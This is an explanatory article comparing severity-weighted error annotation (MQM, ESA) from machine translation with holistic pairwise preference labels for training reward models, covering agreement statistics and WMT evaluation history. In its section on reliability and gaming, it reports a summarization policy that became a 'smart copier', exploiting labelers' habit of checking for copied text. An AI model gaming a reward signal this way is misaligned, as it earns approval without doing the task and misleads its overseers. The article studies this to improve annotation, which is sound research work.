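# Error taxonomies versus holistic judgments in preference annotation for reward models

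## What are the two ways of judging, and what does a reward model need from them?

In preference annotation, annotators judge a language model's outputs, and a reward model learns from their judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers then train another model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its annotators usually see two responses and pick the better one. Machine translation researchers developed a different method, and their main framework for it is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). MQM annotators highlight each error in a text and give it a category and a severity, and fixed weights turn the marks into a score.

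Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. Response A reads, "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, on a mountain it boil at a lower temperature." Response B reads, "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain." An annotator making a holistic pairwise choice picks A, and the dataset records only that A beat B. A second annotator, who marks errors, highlights the comma in A (punctuation, minor) and the word "boil" (grammar, minor), then "90 °C" in B (accuracy, major). If a minor error counts for 1 point and a major error for 5, A has a penalty of 2 and B a penalty of 5. Both annotators favor A, but the error marks also record the size of the gap and the location and type of each error.

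### From choices to a reward model

The usual bridge from choices to scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, sets it out, each item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward modeling uses:

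P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and adjust the whole to reduce this loss, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, pushing almost three times as hard.

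If 100 annotators judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap equals log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. If 95 choose A, the best gap is 2.94. The reward model therefore learns how far apart two responses are from how consistently people choose between them, even though no annotator states a distance.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would work as well as 1.2 and 0.2, because the formula uses only the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and notes that adding a constant to the rewards, even a different one for each prompt, changes no predicted preference. Choices therefore show which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good. An MQM score, by contrast, has a fixed zero, which is a text with no errors.

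### What one bit leaves out

Suppose response B had instead copied A word for word and added one glaring misspelling. Nearly every annotator would still choose A, just as they would when B gets the temperature wrong. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a more serious example. People reject an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice almost unanimously, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same size. Real datasets also typically hold only one comparison for each pair, which cannot show how often people would choose each response. A neural reward model can partly make up for this by pooling evidence from similar pairs, but pooling does not separate how often people prefer something from how much it matters.

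The confusion causes problems when training has to improve the response to one prompt at the expense of another. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model corrects a critical medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while a rival improves its responses to two other prompts by 0.2 units each. The rival wins on two of the three prompts. They prove that no algorithm relying only on such comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and candidates. They also tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on choices without a separate reward model. Average loss fell, but it rose on 27% of the prompts. Training therefore does make such trades, and the choices contain no information about which are worthwhile.

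Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so exact scores are unnecessary and an ordinary binary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry loss. The order is enough for a developer who samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the best. But training a policy to raise its average reward over many prompts also depends on the size of the scores, so Whitfill and Slocum's objection applies there.

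Their remedy was to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. The reward model r is then trained to minimize the squared error (r(y′) − r(y) − w)², where w is the stated payment for replacing response y with response y′. On held-out pairs, a model trained on payments predicted the payments with 56% less error than one trained on choices. The test favors the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict, but the result does indicate that plain choices had not fully captured how strong the preferences were. A stated payment is still a holistic judgment, but it has a magnitude, so annotators can supply more than one bit of information without itemizing anything.

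A holistic judgment does not identify where a fault is or what type it is. Lambert writes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that a single reward number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, and the effects of the annotator's background and the interface. Even when annotators use a graded scale, such as the eight-point scale behind early versions of Anthropic's Claude, developers usually reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Labels on particular stretches of text provide more information, but Lambert notes that they are harder to collect and little used in practice.

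Researchers can turn error marks into a choice between two responses, but they can't recover the marks from the choice. They can total the marks for each response, compare the totals and feed the resulting choice into the Bradley-Terry loss, or use the difference in penalties (3 points in the boiling-water example) where Whitfill and Slocum use a payment. Whether the extra information in the marks is accurate enough to be worth having depends on how people perform the task.

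### Four annotation designs

Annotators may judge an output as a whole or list its errors, and with either method they may see one output or two.

| | One output at a time | Two outputs side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Holistic** | Direct scoring: one overall number, for example from 0 to 100 | A/B choice: which output is better overall |
| **Itemized** | MQM: error marks on a single text | Side-by-side MQM: error marks on two texts of the same source |

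Comparing MQM with A/B choice means moving diagonally across this table, so two things change at once. If the choices turn out more consistent, the cause could be either the absence of itemizing or the presence of a second text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) filled three of the four cells with the same material by having the same three annotators judge each translation under MQM, side-by-side MQM and a side-by-side choice. Their design is not perfectly clean, because the MQM marks date from 2023 and the rest from 2024. The choice also had five options, from much better on one side, through about the same, to much better on the other, so it carried more than one bit.

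Some methods combine both ways of judging. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), another translation protocol, annotators mark errors and their severity, then choose an overall score themselves instead of calculating it from the marks.

The table leaves out a third variable, annotator expertise. Song and colleagues employed professional translators who perform MQM regularly. Preference data for chatbots often comes from contractors whom the developer has screened and briefed but who have no comparable professional background. Agreement figures from translation and chatbot training can therefore differ because of the annotators as well as the task. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, also warn that experts who have long worked with a research team may agree because they know what the project is after rather than because the written instructions are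 clear, so newcomers with the same instructions might not reproduce their labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who flip coins to decide between A and B will agree half the time. Raw percentages hide this, so researchers use coefficients that subtract it. Kappa has the form

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Chance agreement on a balanced two-way choice is 50%, so kappa, the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the labelers achieved, is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

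The correction matters most when tasks differ in their number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked for the best of four texts and agreed among themselves about 60% of the time. This raw rate is well below 73%, but chance agreement is also lower, at 25% if all four positions are equally likely, and the same formula yields 0.47.

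Lopsided labels distort raw agreement in the other direction. Artstein and Poesio describe two annotators who each put 95% of items in one category. Chance alone then produces 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is worse than chance. Error marking has this problem because most words in a competent text are correct, so two annotators could agree about nearly every word and still disagree about every error.

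Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of annotators, missing data, and scales as well as categories. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so the expected disagreement is 0.442. The observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or only 0.095.

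When ratings lie on a scale, alpha can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one, which suits severity scores. The result depends on how the distance between ratings is defined, so two published alphas are comparable only if their distances are comparable. For one small set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff obtains 0.743 when any mismatch counts as full disagreement, 0.815 when the values count as ranks, and 0.849 when they count as quantities.

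Researchers customarily require an alpha of at least 0.8. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's view that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. The InstructGPT labelers' 0.46 is well below that limit, though it counts as "moderate" on a scale popular in medicine. Artstein and Poesio describe deciding what counts as adequate as "little more than a black art" after reviewing a decade of attempts to settle the question.

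These thresholds come from content analysis, where the labels are themselves the finding. A reward model uses labels as training material, and for that purpose the pattern of disagreement matters more than its amount. Take a pair on which 90% of annotators would choose A, and flip 30% of the labels at random. A now wins 66% of the time. The gap that minimizes the loss shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, but A still comes out ahead. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, ran this experiment on four public datasets and found the same effect: predicted probabilities drifted toward 0.5, while the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. (The low end is worse than it sounds, since guessing already gets half the pairs right.)

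Inconsistent annotators can skew ratings in one direction, unlike random label flips. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and filtering out the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. More data of the same kind would not average out this skew. The researchers did not test whether the filtering produces a better reward model.

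### Reliability, validity and resistance to gaming

Reliability is how consistently annotators give the same label to the same item. Kappa and alpha measure only this. Validity is how well the label tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Resistance to gaming is how well the label keeps tracking that quality once a policy is being trained to earn that label.

Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose two annotators always pick the more fluent response and always agree on which one that is. Their kappa is 1, yet both choose B on the boiling-water question and so endorse a false temperature. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an annotator consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer also meant supportive or actionable. Repeating the questions would not expose the problem, because the answers would not change. By contrast, the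 individual labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) seem to have been noisy but roughly right, since taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between reliability and validity in language models judging whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others were minimal edits that altered how far the claim went, with human annotators confirming the direction. Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording edits, as they should, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Human votes can also be predicted partly from surface form. A predictor that used nothing else reproduced 67.4% of the votes in MT-Bench, a public set of comparisons between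 chatbot answers. Good answers may also look different on the surface, so this does not show that the voters ignored content, but it does mean that a judge can agree with them fairly often without assessing content.

In a smaller study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another more (alpha = 0.41) than the human annotators did (0.09). Each judge correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the judges share a model pattern rather than a human standard. But human agreement was close to chance, so the human average is unreliable, and even an excellent judge might have matched it poorly.

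A label that works well on ordinary outputs can fail once a policy learns to game it. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to write summaries, and it became what they call a "smart copier," lifting whole sentences from the article and skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred the results even to reference summaries written by people. One explanation they offer is that some labelers checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. This shortcut is sensible when copying is only one of many things the policy does, since a copied sentence is rarely false. But once copying is rewarded, the policy can pass the check without learning to summarize. The instructions contributed to the problem because they told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues add that it is "perilous" to evaluate such a policy with the labelers who trained it, because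 their approval shows that the policy has fitted their judgments, including any quirks.

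## How does severity-weighted error annotation work, and why did translation adopt it?

Translation researchers also began with holistic judgments, and for nine years their standard method closely resembled the choices in RLHF. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which people judge the output of translation systems. Its organizers have changed the official judging method several times.

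| Years | Method | What annotators do |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Adequacy and fluency | Give each translation two scores from 1 to 5 |
| 2008–2016 | Ranking | Order up to five translations from best to worst |
| 2017–2023 | Direct scoring | Give each translation one score from 0 to 100 |
| From 2021, for testing automatic metrics | MQM | Mark each error with a category and a severity |
| 2024–2025 | ESA | Mark errors with a severity, then give a score from 0 to 100 |
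| 2026 | Contrastive ESA | Do the same for several translations side by side |

### Why WMT dropped ranking

In the first two competitions, judges scored each translation for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency (how well it reads). *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that judges struggled because no instructions explained how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separated a 4 from a 3. Many judges made up their own rules or used the scales only to rank translations against each other. The two scores also correlated so closely that judges may not have been distinguishing adequacy from fluency.

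Many judges were ranking translations anyway, so the organizers tried asking for rankings directly. Judges saw up to five translations of a sentence at a time and ordered them from best to worst, with ties allowed. According to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), ranking took less effort than the two scales, and judges agreed with each other more. WMT made ranking its official method in 2008.

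Ranking also yields a lot of data, because an ordering of five translations contains ten pairwise comparisons. WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016) reports 542,000 pairwise judgments from 150 annotators, who worked a total of 939 hours. One judgment could count for several systems if they had produced the same output. A statistical model called TrueSkill then estimated each system's strength from its wins and losses, much as the Bradley-Terry model does for responses.

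The next year WMT replaced all this with a single score from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces the switch to two findings. A 2013 experiment found that judges scored more consistently on a continuous scale than on a five-point scale, and a 2016 analysis found that fluency scores added little to adequacy scores. Neither finding counts against ranking, since both concern only scores.

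Ranking had drawbacks, which *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes. A screen cannot hold every system's version of a long document, so each judge compares only a few systems at a time. A system shown beside strong rivals then looks worse than it is, unless a statistical model corrects for the rivals' strength. The corrected ranking is harder to interpret than a plain average, and an average rank does not measure how good the translations are. Reward models trained on choices share this last limitation because their scores also have no fixed zero. These drawbacks do not include people ranking less reliably than they score.

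Direct scoring was cheap because crowd workers could rate translations into English by comparing them with a human translation, without knowing the source language. But as machine translation improved, the scores became misleading. In 2018 one research team claimed that machine translation of Chinese news had reached human quality, but professional translators could still tell it from human translation. Freitag and colleagues argue that every score or ranking already depends on noticing errors. A rater who has to reduce those errors to one number may rush, and may weight them in a way that doesn't suit the purpose of the evaluation. They proposed having raters write down the errors, then weighting them in a separate step.

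### Marking the errors

MQM came out of two European Union research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. It consists of a large catalog of error types, from which users select the ones they need, along with suggested rules for scoring. Freitag and colleagues worked with professional translators to select this set:

| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
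| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, character encoding |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for the context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers or times |
| Other | Anything else |
| Source error | A mistake in the original text |
| Non-translation | Text too garbled for the annotator to pick out separate errors |

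The annotator sees the whole document next to its translation and works through it one segment at a time, with one or more sentences per segment. The annotator highlights the wrong words in the translation or, if the translation has left something out, the missing words in the source. The marks should be as fine-grained as possible, so two mistranslated words in one sentence are two errors. If several errors affect the same stretch of text, the annotator marks only the most severe. A phrase that would be fine elsewhere is an error if it does not suit this document.

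The annotator then chooses a category and, independently of it, a severity. Major errors may confuse or mislead the reader because they significantly change the meaning or appear somewhere prominent. Minor errors are noticeable but wouldn't mislead the reader. The neutral level is for remarks that reflect only the annotator's taste. The annotator marks at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst five if there are more.

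Fixed weights turn the marks into a penalty:

| Severity | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | All others | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | All others | 1 |
| Neutral | All | 0 |

For an ordinary segment, the calculation is

penalty = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors other than punctuation) + 0.1 × (minor punctuation errors)

A perfect segment scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 25, the same as five major errors. If several annotators mark the same segment, its score is the average of their scores, and a system's score is the average over its segments.

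Punctuation has its own weight because minor slips are common. In Freitag and colleagues' German data, punctuation made up about a fifth of all marked errors, and some systems used the wrong style of quotation marks throughout. Software can fix such mistakes easily, so they get a low weight and do little more than break ties. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as when "Let's eat, grandma" becomes "Let's eat grandma," is still a major error. In the boiling-water example, the comma in response A would now add 0.1 points to its penalty instead of 1. The penalty would fall from 2 to 1.1, and A's lead over B would grow from 3 points to 3.9.

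### Where the weights come from

Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. For each combination, they drew 10,000 artificial test sets by sampling segments with replacement, and counted how often the systems ranked in the same order as on the full data. Weights of 5, 1 and 0.1 reproduced that order 39% of the time for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English. One combination with a major weight of 10 reached 43% for English to German but only 19% for Chinese to English. Freitag and colleagues also preferred the weights of 5, 1 and 0.1 because the resulting ranking matched one from professional translators who had scored the same texts on a plain scale.

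This procedure selects weights that rank translation systems stably, but it does not establish that a major error harms a reader five times as much as a minor one. Some separate evidence supports the ratio. ESA annotators mark errors and also give their own overall score, so Kocmi and colleagues could look for the major-error weight that best predicted those scores. For annotators working on English to German, that weight was 4.8.

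Other versions of MQM use different weights. The standard that Freitag and colleagues started from recommended 0 for no severity, 1 for minor, 10 for major and 100 for critical. Current MQM guidance sets the defaults at 0, 1, 5 and 25. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text, and they expected judgments about it to be highly subjective. Whitfill and Slocum objected that pairwise choices can give a spelling error and dangerous medical advice the same importance. Error marks reduce that problem only as far as the severity scale separates errors. Without a critical level, a wrong drug dose and a wrong hotel check-in time can both be major errors, and each counts as much as five spelling mistakes.

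### From two scores to a preference

The weights can determine which of two translations scores better. Suppose a German notice reads, "Die Sitzung wurde auf Dienstag verschoben, weil der Raum nicht verfügbar war." Translation A reads, "The meeting was moved to Thursday because the room was not available." It has one major error, translating *Dienstag* (Tuesday) as "Thursday." Translation B reads, "The meeting were moved to Tuesday because the the room was not availible." It gets the day right but has three minor errors: "were," the repeated "the," and the misspelled "availible."

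| Weight of a major error | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Preferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | A | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | B | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | B | 7 |

The annotator's marks are the same in every row. B wins whenever a major error counts for more than three minor ones, and most people who plan to attend the meeting would presumably prefer B. A lower weight for major errors might be right for a bilingual brochure in which the day hardly matters. A holistic annotator makes the same trade-off but doesn't record it, so nobody can redo it later. With error marks, a developer can change the weights and recompute every preference in the dataset without hiring annotators again.

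In a reward model's training data, the output with the lower penalty becomes the chosen response. The size of the difference between the two penalties affects training only if the developer replaces the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with one like Whitfill and Slocum's.

Ties are more common with error annotation than with direct scores, because many good translations contain nothing to mark. In WMT's English–German MQM data from 2023, 30.8% of segments had no errors, according to Kocmi and colleagues, while 5.2% of the direct scores were 100. If errors in one translation were independent of errors in the other, about 9% of pairs would have no errors in either. The true share is probably higher, since a sentence that is easy for one system tends to be easy for another. The developer can drop these pairs or train the reward model to give both outputs the same score.

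Near-ties are harder to handle. One wrong quotation mark produces a margin of 0.1, and if the dataset records only the winner, that pair looks the same as one with a margin of 20. Freitag and colleagues also had to decide how to treat small differences when they compared automatic metrics with human scores pair by pair. They ignored pairs whose direct scores were less than 25 points apart on the 100-point scale, but counted every MQM difference, however small. They expected small MQM differences to be meaningful and had no way to set a comparable threshold.

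### Re-judging the 2020 competition

Freitag and colleagues tested MQM on news translations from WMT 2020, using 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations. In the German set, three were by people and seven by machines, while the English set had two by people and eight by machines. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors, and three of them rated each translation of a segment, for about 102,500 ratings in all. Each translator judged all ten versions of a document in random order, without knowing who or what had produced them.

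The study compared these ratings with three other sets of scores for the same material:

- WMT's own scores from 0 to 100. A mix of researchers and translators had judged the German, while crowd workers had judged the English against a human translation. After quality control, fewer than one rating per segment remained on average.
- Scores from crowd workers on a scale from 0 to 6.
- Scores on that same scale from a separate group of professional translators, again with three ratings per segment.

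For English to German, the systems ranked as follows.

| System | WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
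| VolcTrans | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

Human P's rank changed the most, from last in WMT's ranking to third under MQM, ahead of every machine system. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing human translation as much as they could, with different vocabulary and sentence structure. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. To penalize a free translation, an MQM rater has to mark the words that are wrong, and a good paraphrase may have none. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar in summarization, where labelers seemed to reward copied sentences because copying is easy to verify.

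For Chinese to English, WMT had scored only one of the two human translations and ranked it last of nine. Under MQM, both human translations ranked ahead of every machine system, with penalties of 3.43 and 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine system.

MQM ratings also showed about twice as many statistically significant differences between the systems as WMT's scores had. Some of that increase must come from the number of ratings, since MQM had three per segment and WMT had fewer than one.

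The results mattered most for a second WMT competition, in which researchers submit automatic metrics, programs that score translations. The organizers assess a metric by how closely its scores follow human scores, so poor human scores make good metrics look bad. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's human scores with MQM scores, the average correlation between metrics and human judgments across systems rose from 0.54 to 0.88 for German and from 0.32 to 0.55 for English. Almost every metric agreed with MQM more closely than WMT's human scores did. The metrics competition adopted MQM as its standard in 2021.

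Those correlations leave out the human translations. When Freitag and colleagues included them, the average rank correlation for German fell from 0.64 to 0.12, because MQM ranked the human translations far above the machine translations and the metrics did not.

MQM cost three times as much as either set of scores on the 0–6 scale, so Freitag and colleagues also estimated how many ratings a competition needs. They simulated smaller projects by resampling their data, and looked for the number of ratings at which the ranking of systems would have an expected rank correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from all the data. With ten systems, that means about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order. English to German needed 951 ratings per system and Chinese to English needed 3,720, assuming one rating per segment and every system judged on the same segments. Spreading the ratings over many documents,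 with only three consecutive segments from each, also helped.

These simulations used the study's own full ranking as the target, so the numbers measure stability, not correctness. They also apply to averages. When the aim is to rank ten systems, mistakes across hundreds of ratings can cancel out. But a preference dataset for a reward model needs labels for individual outputs, often from one annotator each, so a method that ranks systems well may still produce poor training labels.

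### Was it the error marks or the experts?

The MQM ratings differed from WMT's original evaluation in several ways. The raters were professionals, they marked errors, and they judged each segment more often. For English output, they also worked from the Chinese source instead of a reference translation. The scores on the 0–6 scale help separate the effects of these differences. The next table shows how many pairs of systems each method ranked in the same order as MQM.

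| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's scores | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, with one tie |

Professionals who rated translations without marking errors produced almost the same ranking as MQM. The only pair in the opposite order was eTranslation and Tencent, whose MQM penalties differ by 0.02. The professionals also ranked every human translation, including Human P, above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, replacing crowd workers with professionals on the same scale raised the number of pairs ranked in the same order as MQM from 27 to 44, and the two groups cost about the same. If a developer only wants to know which system is better, expertise seems to provide most of the benefit and error marking very little.

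Two things weaken this comparison. The professionals gave three ratings per segment for Chinese to English and the crowd workers gave one, so averaging may account for part of the improvement. Freitag and colleagues also chose their MQM weights partly to match the professional scores, so the agreement between the two is not entirely independent. That choice can't have mattered much, though, because ranking the German systems by major errors alone gives the same order as the professionals' plain scores, whatever weight a major error carries.

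MQM and the professionals' plain scores agreed less on individual segments than on systems, with a segment-level rank correlation of only about 0.5. Without ties, that would mean the two methods agree on the better translation in three pairs out of four. Reward models learn from judgments of individual outputs, so the choice of method could matter much more for them than the system rankings suggest. The correlation does not show which method is right when they differ, although MQM raters agreed with one another more than the scalar raters did.

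Freitag and colleagues consider plain scores from professionals good enough for a competition like WMT, but recommend MQM when systems are close in quality. Their example is a pair of Chinese–English systems, Tencent and DiDi, which scored 3.99 and 3.95 on the 0–6 scale and received MQM penalties of 5.19 and 5.48. MQM scores are more spread out in general, so the raw gaps are not directly comparable. As a share of the distance between the best and worst machine systems, the gap is about 29% on the plain scale and 35% under MQM, a small improvement.

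The clearer advantage of error marks is that they show a development team which kinds of error to work on. Tohoku and eTranslation had similar total penalties for German, at 2.02 and 2.33, but Tohoku was the best machine system on accuracy and average on fluency, while eTranslation was excellent on fluency and weaker on accuracy. Overall scores alone would have hidden this difference. Mistranslation accounted for more than half of the machine systems' total penalty, and their penalty for it was over four times that of the human translators.

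### Problems with adding up penalties

The formula calculates quality as a sum of error penalties, and Kocmi and colleagues raise two objections to this, one of which concerns length. A translation with two major errors has a penalty of 10. If the same source text and translation appear twice in a row, the penalty becomes 20, even though the translation is no worse. The cap of five errors per segment limits this effect but creates another distortion, since a long segment with five major errors then scores the same as one with ten.

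Versions of MQM for commercial translation divide the error total by the number of words to adjust for length. Kocmi and colleagues found some evidence against doing this. In their data, the annotator's overall score for a segment correlated at −0.52 with the number of major errors, but at only −0.37 with that number relative to length. Annotators apparently respond more to how many serious errors they find than to how densely the errors occur.

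Length is less of a problem in translation than it would be for a chatbot. Two translations of the same sentence are usually about equally long, and a translator who shortens the text by leaving something out gets an omission error. Two answers to an open question can differ in length by a factor of ten. The longer one has more room for errors, and there is no source text to check for what the shorter one left out.

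The other objection is that one mistake can count twice. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension," which a system translated into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben." The German verb means "entered" in the sense of typing something in. The correct verb, *eintreten*, also needs a different auxiliary, *bin* instead of *habe*, so the annotator marked two words for one wrong choice. If both marks were major, the penalty would be 10, and the translation would score worse than one with a single mistranslation and four spelling mistakes. The annotator's own overall score was a fairly lenient 70 out of 100.

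The rule against marking the same stretch of text twice does not prevent one error from being counted twice when it affects two words in different parts of the sentence. The rule can also undercount errors, because two unrelated errors in one phrase count only once. The penalty therefore depends partly on grammar and word order, not just on the number of translation errors.

The taxonomy can also penalize good translation choices. Addition was one of the few categories in which human translators did worse than machines. In German, they received 0.067 penalty points per segment, against 0.025 for machines. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the translators added words for clarity or fluency that were accurate in context but had no counterpart in the source. If so, annotators who followed the instructions correctly lowered the scores of better translations.

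### ESA and the return of comparison

MQM is also expensive. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that it can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct scoring, because the task is slower and trained annotators can charge twice as much. Some languages have hardly any trained annotators. The alternative Kocmi and colleagues propose, ESA, saves time by dropping the error categories. Annotators still mark errors, but they choose the overall score themselves instead of calculating it with a formula. They can therefore treat *habe* and *eingegeben* as one mistake, and they don't have to give a long paragraph a worse score just because it has room for more errors.

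WMT adopted ESA for its main competition in 2024. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ESA sorted the systems into 37% more statistically distinct groups than direct scoring had, with half as many annotations. ESA remained the main method the following year, though two language pairs used MQM (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

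WMT (2026) announced that annotators would again see several translations together that year, and described this as one of the year's largest changes. In this method, called contrastive ESA, annotators mark the errors in each translation on the screen and give each translation a score from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. WMT also switched its test of automatic metrics to these scores. The findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale."

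Zouhar and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that an annotator who sees several translations together has to read the source only once and, after finding a mistake in one translation, is more likely to spot it in the next. In their test on English to Japanese, showing three translations at a time reduced the average time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7. Because every translation still receives its own score, the organizers can take a simple average and don't need a model like TrueSkill to correct for which other translations it was shown with. There is still some reason to correct for this, since a stronger translation on the same screen had a very small but consistent effect on the scores of the others.

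## How well do annotators agree when they mark errors?

Error marks record more detail than a preference choice, so annotators have more to disagree about. For example, a German leaflet might read, "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten vor dem Essen ein," and a system might translate it as "Take the tablet before meals." *Tabletten* is plural, so the translation should say "tablets." Two annotators might both notice this error but mark it differently.

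| Level | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error in the segment? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Span | "tablet" | "the tablet" | Partial |
| Category | Grammar | Mistranslation | No |
| Severity | Minor | Major, since a patient might take too few | No |
| Penalty | 1 | 5 | No |

A third annotator might also notice the singular but mark nothing, having decided that the dosage on the box rules out any misunderstanding. The annotators would then disagree at the top level too.

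The agreement figure for the first two annotators depends on the level. If each word counts only as marked or unmarked, they agree on four words out of five, and kappa is 0.55. If the category has to match as well, they agree on three words, and kappa falls to 0.23. Many studies use another measure, F1, which leaves out the text that neither annotator marked:

F1 = 2 × (marks in common) / (annotator 1's marks + annotator 2's marks)

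F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and, unlike kappa, does not correct for chance agreement. In the tablet example, it is 1 if any overlap between two spans counts as a match, 0.75 if matches are counted by character, and 0 if the severity must match.

Some disagreements between annotators have little effect on the final score. Under the usual MQM weights, the length of a span doesn't affect the penalty, and the category rarely does. A reward model trained on total penalties is therefore affected mainly by disagreement over whether something is an error and how severe it is. A model trained to predict the marks themselves is also affected by disagreement over span length and category.

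### Why annotators disagree

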